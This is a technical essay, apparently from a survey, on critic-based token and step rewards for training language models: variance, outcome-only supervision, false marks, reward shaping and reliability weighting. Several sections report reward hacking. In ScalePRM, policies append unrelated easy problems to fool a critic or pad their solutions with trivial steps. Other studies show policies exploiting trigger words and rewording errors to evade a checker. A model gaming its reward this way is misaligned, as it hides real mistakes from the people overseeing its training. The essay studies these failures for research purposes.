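A critic can save as much compute as it uses if its marks make each update less noisy. Suppose a summary has 40 statements, each independently wrong 5 percent of the time, and each error subtracts one point from the reward. If the whole summary gets one score, the weight on each statement in the update depends on all 40 statements and has a variance of 40 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.9. If each statement gets only its own penalty, the variance is 0.0475. The average update is the same either way, because errors in the other 39 statements are independent of the one being scored. Training with a single score therefore takes about 40 times as many summaries to get an equally precise update.

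Real outputs don't divide this neatly, because an early statement can cause later errors. BALTO's variance theorem likewise guarantees less noise only under certain conditions. To measure the benefit in practice, Singh and colleagues calculated

$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,\langle u,\hat h\rangle\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

where $u$ is the update and $\hat h$ is a separate estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. An update scores higher if it agrees with that direction, and lower if much of its size is noise. With four continuations per cut, the dense reward scored 1.56 times as high as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as high per generated token. Six independent segments would suggest a larger gain per update. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the dense credit is added to GRPO's advantage, so the noise in that advantage remains.

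Marks can save even more when every output to a prompt fails. If a solution has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 80 percent of the time, only 1.2 percent of its solutions are completely correct. In 91 percent of cases, all eight attempts at a prompt fail, even though the average attempt contains 16 correct steps. In VPPO's idealized case, the saving grew exponentially with the number of steps, and *h1* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model of long tasks.

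Groups containing only wrong answers were common in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, making up 36 and 39 percent of GRPO's groups on the two models that benefited from choosing problems. If the continuations all fail too, they assign no credit, but a critic can still mark the wrong step. The study therefore doesn't test critics where they should have the greatest advantage.

### Whether outcomes are enough

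Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that learning from final outcomes need not be much harder statistically than learning from step rewards. They consider $n$ recorded attempts of $H$ steps, each with only a total score. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match these totals, then passes them to any algorithm that requires step rewards. For a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true expected reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the expected reward under the reconstructed step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

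$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often the recorded attempts do. The number of attempts needed therefore grows polynomially with the number of steps rather than exponentially.

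This is surprising because the learner could overrate one step and underrate the next by the same amount, and the totals would still match. But suppose attempts can reach a shared midpoint through opening A or B, then finish with ending C or D. If the learner overrates A by one point, it has to underrate both C and D by one point to match the totals. It must then overrate B by one point as well, so the comparison between A and B doesn't change.

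The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the recorded attempts cover what the new policy would do. It applies to a fixed dataset, while the policies in GRPO and PPO generate new outputs as they learn. The practical difference could also be large, even if the problem is "not much harder" in theory. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with total scores. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. With $H = 20$ steps, the extra factor of $H$ could mean 20 times as much data.

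The argument is also weaker for language models that generate one token at a time. The state is then the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case, covering states and actions essentially means covering whole outputs, which can require exponentially more data. Guarantees for step rewards have the same problem. The two kinds of supervision can still have similar bounds, but if both bounds are enormous, we can infer little from their similarity about how much data and compute training needs.

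Mathematical solutions often break the assumption about sums too, because one wrong step can spoil the answer. Ren and Xie show that learning from outcomes can require exponentially many attempts when an attempt succeeds only if every step does. In their worst case, a learner needs at least 262,144 recorded attempts at a 20-step task to get within one eighth of the best success rate. Actual training is rarely this hard, because a pretrained policy already solves some problems and its skills carry over to others.

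Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similarly mixed conclusion for a learner that collects its own attempts. Under a suitable coverage condition, their algorithm for outcome rewards comes within about a factor of $H$ of a comparable result for step rewards. But they also construct a problem with only two steps where step rewards require on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while outcome rewards require a number exponential in $d$, the number of dimensions in the reward function.

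Jia and colleagues also show that rewarding each step by how much it changes the expected final reward preserves the best policy, but rewarding it by the expected final reward itself can make a worse policy look best. The segment credits in Singh and colleagues' study take the first form. A critic's fixed penalties aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, even if every mark is correct. The comparisons between outcome and step rewards assume that the step rewards are right on average, so their sample savings don't account for a critic's false marks and missed errors.

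## What goes wrong when the critic is wrong

A critic can judge 97 percent of tokens correctly and still put most of its penalties on correct text. Suppose 28 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are wrong, which is close to the average for the financial answers in the BALTO study. A critic that catches 90 percent of the wrong tokens and falsely marks 3 percent of the correct ones will mark about 25 wrong tokens and 29 correct ones. The table shows the same calculation for a worse policy and a better one.

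| Wrong tokens per 1,000 | True marks | False marks | Share of marks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 27 | 23% |
| 28 | 25 | 29 | 54% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 30 | 87% |

The number of false marks is nearly the same in every row, because nearly all the text is correct. As the policy improves, true marks disappear, so a smaller share of the marks is right even though the critic is as accurate as before. For nine marks in ten to be right, the false-mark rate would have to be below 0.3 percent in the middle row and about 0.05 percent in the last.

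Current models are far from that on subtle errors. *JuICE* (2026) collects 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors in long answers, each confirmed by native speakers. The best of the ten models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 percent of the erroneous text, and 54 percent of what it marked was a real error, the same share as in the middle row.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

As with Text2Grad's critic, false marks that fall at random still leave wrong tokens with the heavier average penalty, here 0.90 against 0.03. When training assigns advantages directly, the 0.03 that all tokens share has no effect on average. If $f$ is the shared penalty, its expected update at any position is

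$$-f\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = -f\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible tokens $a$ always add up to 1. Only the remaining 0.87 teaches the policy anything, and it falls on wrong tokens. The false marks still add noise, so training needs more outputs to average it out.

With undiscounted returns, the shared part does matter, because each additional token lowers the return by 0.03 on average, regardless of its content. False marks take an average of 29 points from a 1,000-token answer and about 15 from a 500-token answer, so even random false marks train the policy to write less.

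The figure of 0.87 is 1 minus the rate of false marks minus the rate of missed errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) calls this quantity $J$ and surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers, most of which accept or reject a whole answer. In theory, if mistakes are random, the speed of learning is proportional to $J$, so learning stops when $J$ is 0 and reverses below 0. In one experiment the survey covers, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting $J$ of 0.4. The theory is therefore a rough guide, and tolerance to noise depends heavily on the model.

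The survey also seems to contradict BALTO's test with added noise, where false marks did more harm than missed errors at the same rate. In experiments on writing code with $J$ fixed at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 with a checker that mostly rejected correct programs, 14.6 with one that mostly accepted faulty programs, and 20.8 with a clean checker. Both results make sense if the damage depends on how many wrong labels a given error rate produces. BALTO's answers were mostly correct, so false marks would outnumber missed errors at the same rate. If most of the programs were faulty, as the low scores suggest, wrongly accepting them would produce more bad labels than wrongly rejecting correct ones.

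Consistent mistakes are worse than random ones because they don't average out. Suppose the critic's 29 false marks all fall on percentages, which it marks every time. A correct percentage then gets −1, a heavier penalty than the average wrong token gets. The policy can avoid this penalty by writing "revenue fell" instead of "revenue fell 11.4 percent", even when it could give the correct figure. In general, if the critic falsely marks token $a$ with probability $f_a$, the expected update from these marks is $-\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)f_a$. Training lowers the expected number of false marks, whether or not that improves the text.

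In experiments with whole-answer checkers, when a checker wrongly accepted answers because they contained the word "python", the policy's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat what triggers the errors. Consistent rejections also change behavior, and a policy whose checker rejected English answers learned to answer in Chinese.

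A critic that marks errors may often miss the same kinds of errors. In *JuICE*, models often overlooked faults of connotation, specificity and missing context that local readers noticed. In a story set in Indonesia, for instance, jasmine appears as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. Adding more critics may not help much, since one study in the survey found that nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes.

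### Why exact marks can change the goal

Mistakes aren't the only problem, because penalties for correct marks can also change which policy is best. The main exception is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from one state to the next:

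$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over an output of $T$ tokens, the potentials in between cancel, like the sentence scores in the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of every finished output is 0, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This sum depends only on the prompt, so it changes the total reward of every output to that prompt by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking of policies.

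In the revenue sentence, let the potential be minus the number of marked tokens so far. It falls from 0 to −1 at "11.4", so that token gets −1, as in scheme (b). But the potential must return to 0 when the sentence ends, so "2024" gets +1. Ordinary penalties don't add the lost points back, so an output with three marked tokens scores 3 points lower than a clean one, and training optimizes for fewer marks as a separate objective.

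*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any added reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy look best, unless the task has some special structure. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. With potential-based rewards, the penalties for riding away would have cancelled the rewards for riding towards the goal on each circle.

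This guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses. A bad critic could slow learning but couldn't change which policy is best. The same paper says that the potential may change during training, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026), which gives a token-level form of this shaping, recommends keeping it fixed. For the potentials to cancel, each must have the same value when it is subtracted as when it was added, so retraining the critic is safe as long as a single version scores each output from beginning to end.

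The drawback is that potential-based marks can't train the policy to pursue anything the original reward ignores. Klassen notes that, for any policy, the shaping lowers both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantage doesn't change. The marks can only help estimate the advantages during training. If the final score ignores invented facts, a critic can discourage them only by changing the goal, which is probably why most of the systems described earlier use plain penalties.

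Plain penalties need careful scaling, though. Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point, a wrong or omitted claim earns 0, and an error costs $c$ for each of its $m$ tokens. A claim that is right with probability $p$ is worth including only if

$$p - (1-p)\,c\,m > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{cm}{1+cm}$$

With $c = 0.2$, the weight RELC gave its marks, a two-token figure is worth including if it has at least a 29 percent chance of being right, while a ten-token explanation needs a 67 percent chance. Some caution about doubtful claims is welcome, but the threshold should depend on how much harm an error would do, and here it depends on the claim's length in tokens. Dividing each penalty by the span's length would fix this.

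Even a perfect critic wouldn't remove the incentive to say less. If error marks are the only reward, an empty answer gets the highest possible score because it contains no errors. Conversely, repeated bonuses for each step can favor longer attempts, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out.

### How policies exploited a step critic

*ScalePRM* reports several of these problems from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based on the judgments of a 14-billion-parameter critic. The critic comments on each step of a solution, judges the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole answer. *ScalePRM* tested several reward designs, and the policy learned to exploit three of them, each in a different way.

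The simplest design based the reward only on the critic's final verdict, giving 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The policy learned to attempt the problem, write an answer, and then solve an unrelated, much easier problem. In one example, it had to find how long a walk takes, which is 204 minutes. It answered 2.5, a walking speed, and went on to multiply a small matrix by −1/2. The critic judged the easy problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the critic's rewards reached their maximum, while accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward unless the solution had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

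A second design rewarded the share of correct steps as well. With $k$ of $n$ steps judged correct and a final verdict $y$ of 0 or 1, the reward was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Each bad step in an $n$-step solution lowers the reward by $0.4/n$, so a solution with more steps loses less for each mistake. The policy began to split simple operations into many steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, some of which did little more than restate the notation. The longer version also lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, a mistake absent from the shorter version, and corrects it two steps later. At 39 steps, that mistake could reduce the reward by only about 0.01.

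The third design had the opposite effect. It gave each step $+1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if wrong, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution, then normalized these rewards over all steps in the group and added them up from each step to the end. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. The normalization caused this, since a perfect solution's raw rewards total 1 however many steps it has. Suppose a group contains two perfect solutions, one with a single step and one with ten. The mean reward over all 11 steps is 0.18, so the single step, at 1, is far above the mean, and each of the ten steps, at 0.1, is below it. After dividing by the standard deviation and summing, the single-step solution gets +3.2 and the first step of the ten-step solution gets −3.2.

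Of the three exploits, only the appended problems clearly fooled the critic. The other two follow from the reward formula and could appear even if the critic's marks were perfect. The same is true of the way models trained with VPPO split safe steps to earn prefix rewards.

The most reliable fix was to go back to using the critic's final verdict as the reward, while keeping the format checks. This averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for training on the correct answers. The policy still benefits from the step-by-step reasoning the critic does before its verdict, but every token gets the same advantage.

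Step judgments did better in one other design, which removed a token's advantage whenever it conflicted with the judgment of its step. This design averaged 44.0 percent on three benchmarks, about 3 points more than using the final verdict alone. Without the paper's "step penalties", however, it also produced longer and longer solutions. As the solutions grew, the critic found fewer of the mistakes in them, so conflicts became rare and most tokens kept their original advantage. The paper gives no formula for the step penalties, so this result is hard to build on.

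### When a wrong reward does no harm

Not every wrong reward hurts training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on how fast the policy's true reward rises.

| Wrong reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to produce the bad output |
| A bad output gets a middling score and is more likely than the best one | Harmful: training can stall at the bad output |
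| The wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Harmless, unless the output is one of the best |
| The output is very unlikely at the start | Harmless |
| A mediocre output gets a low score and is more likely than the best one | Helpful: the policy doesn't stall at the mediocre output |

The last row follows from how fast training changes an output's *logit*, the number that the policy converts into a probability. In the simplest case, the logit of output $y$ changes at the rate $\pi(y)A(y)$, its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the best output's advantage is 1.62 and the mediocre one's is 1.42. The best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at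 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. If the critic wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, that output's logit falls slightly, and the best output's logit grows fastest.

Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall at the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is unlikely enough at the start. If the best output starts with probability $p$, training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct reward and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ with the wrong one. Ignoring constants, this guarantees only that the correct reward takes about 3 times as long as the wrong one when $p$ is one in a million, although the actual ratio could be much larger.

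The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, a simple kind of policy, and outputs that share no features. When the mediocre and best outputs are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the stall may not happen. This exception matters for error marking because an answer with one wrong figure shares nearly all its words with the corrected version. The analysis also covers only rewards for whole outputs. By analogy, a false mark on a dull but acceptable phrase might help the policy find a better one, but nobody has shown this for token-level marks.

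An experiment by Shang and colleagues with a real language model partly supports the idea. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. In one version, the model earned half a point for each instruction it followed. In the other, it earned a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at first, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught both. When the two were about equally hard, both versions tended to work. In some other cases, half points succeeded where the stricter reward failed.

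The classification predicts training results only weakly. The researchers used it to exclude harmless errors from a standard accuracy test for reward models, then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted test usually predicted the improvement better than the standard one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. F1 can also be a poor measure of an error-marking critic, because two critics with the same F1 can have very different effects if one makes its mistakes on text the policy often writes and the other on text it almost never writes.

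### A fixed critic and a changing policy

Most of the critics described earlier stay frozen while the policy changes. A critic that was accurate on the policy's first outputs may be less accurate on its later ones, and several studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey found such a decline. One process reward model became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. When a weak judge supplied the rewards for medical answers, it was wrong about 39 percent of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65 percent later. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

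In another study, a checker without a reference answer rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. The gap arose because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The models had not learned to fool the checker, since they didn't train against it.

Wording can also account for part of a policy's apparent progress. After researchers trained a policy with a process reward model, they rephrased its solutions and scored them again, and 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared. The policy had evidently learned to use wording that the reward model scored higher. This doesn't show that the wording was hiding mistakes, because a sound solution could also lose reward when rephrased.

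A frozen scorer can even give bad text higher scores than good text from the start. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a student model writes and a teacher model scores every token. A token's advantage is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. The teacher doesn't mark errors, but like a critic, it gives each token its own signal. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter student, the training curves looked normal throughout, but 99.4 percent of the student's answers ended up hitting the length limit, and 38 percent were severely repetitive.

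The teacher rarely wrote such text. Yet when Cui and colleagues ranked the answers the student wrote before training by the teacher's scores, the top tenth were longer and more repetitive than the rest and almost never correct. Training then made these rare answers common. Checking a critic on typical outputs could miss this problem, so it also helps to read the highest-scoring outputs before training. Leaving out of the updates any answers that hit the length limit reversed the collapse and raised average accuracy from 10.2 to 13.2 percent. Starting from a fine-tuned student, which seldom wrote such answers, avoided the collapse.

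The greatest worry with error-marking critics is that the policy will keep making a mistake but word it so that the critic misses it. Instead of "revenue fell 11.4 percent", it might write "revenue declined by roughly a tenth", which could be just as wrong but harder to check. This is plausible because critics consistently miss some kinds of errors and policies learn what scores well, but the studies above don't directly show it happening to marked errors. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much tests on fixed outputs understate this kind of exploitation. To find out, people would have to mark errors in a sample of outputs from before and after training and compare how many the critic missed. The published checks of Text2Grad's and BALTO's critics give one set of accuracy figures per task and don't make this comparison.

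Two experiments suggest that policies don't always exploit a critic's errors. In one 800-step experiment, faulty unit tests accepted some wrong programs, but the share of accepted programs that were wrong didn't grow, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. In the other, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and the policy never exploited two of them.

### Weighting marks by their reliability

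If the critic could flag its doubtful marks, training could give them less weight. The weights have to separate good marks from bad ones, because reducing them all equally does little more than shrink the updates. Suppose that 25 of the 54 marks in the first example are on figures and 23 of these are right, while only 2 of the 29 marks on phrasing are right. If each mark is weighted by the accuracy of its type, 0.92 for figures and 0.07 for phrasing, about 85 percent of the total penalty falls on faulty text, up from 46 percent. But the policy then learns almost nothing about phrasing errors.

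Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a step critic to estimate its own reliability. They take a partial solution, sample 16 continuations and count how many reach the right answer. The critic learns to predict the chance of success, $\mu$, together with a concentration, $\kappa$, which is high when the prediction is firm. The uncertainty of a step is then

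$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, the uncertainty is 0.26 when $\kappa$ is 2 and 0.06 when $\kappa$ is 50. When the critic was used to pick the best of 16 solutions, discounting uncertain steps raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average over an ordinary process reward model. Li and colleagues tested this only for choosing among solutions and deciding where to use more computation. They didn't use it to train the policy, which could then have exploited the critic's confident mistakes. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates uncertainty about the critic from uncertainty about the policy, and its reported gains are likewise in predicting rewards and choosing answers.

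Penalties also need a different formula. Li and colleagues subtract a multiple of the uncertainty $\sigma$ from the score, which makes sense for rewarding good steps. But subtracting it from a penalty of −1 would make the penalty larger when the critic is less certain. Multiplying the penalty by a weight that shrinks as uncertainty grows avoids this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses such a weight and never lets it become negative, so it can weaken a reward without reversing it.

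However, a critic that has learned to mark every percentage as an error may be certain each time, and reliability weights would leave those marks at full strength. Methods that correct for known error rates have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that these methods worked when mistakes were random within each class of answer, but one failed on wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. ProVer tests a mark by continuing from before and after it. This gives evidence that doesn't depend on the critic's confidence, but only where success is easy to measure.

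### Retraining the critic and keeping an outcome reward

Retraining can remove a weakness once someone has found it. In one study from the survey, researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong answers it accepted fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses seen with the original judge didn't recur. But a new search found other strings that still fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 percent of the time. Retraining an error-marking critic would also require new labels on the policy's latest outputs. If these labels come from the same model that trained the critic, they will probably miss the same errors.

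Occasional access to a perfect checker has limited benefit. In the experiments with trigger words, using one at every tenth training step turned a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using one at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. If marks behave the same way, occasional small batches of human labels won't correct a critic with a serious, consistent fault.

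An outcome reward, such as a check of the final answer, gives steadier protection because it applies to every output, but it has to be large enough to outweigh false marks. If a right answer earns 1 and each marked token earns −1, the 29 false marks in the first example would outweigh the reward. Capping the total penalty on each output at a value below 1 prevents this. Every right answer then scores above 0 and every wrong one scores 0 or less, whatever the critic marks. The marks can still distinguish between two right answers or two wrong ones.

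VeriGate follows a stricter rule and uses the critic only when every attempt at a problem fails. This avoided the reward hacking that its developers saw when a process reward model supplied the whole reward. In that setup, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on grade-school problems fell from 71 to 31 percent. However, under the stricter rule the critic can no longer correct a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

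Translations, summaries and essays have no such check. A second judge can take its place, but judges tend to make the same mistakes, and they may all be measuring the wrong thing. In a study of rubric rewards, training with a strong judge that applied the criteria correctly still produced a policy whose answers were often worse overall. When other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred those from the model before this training on 78 percent of prompts.
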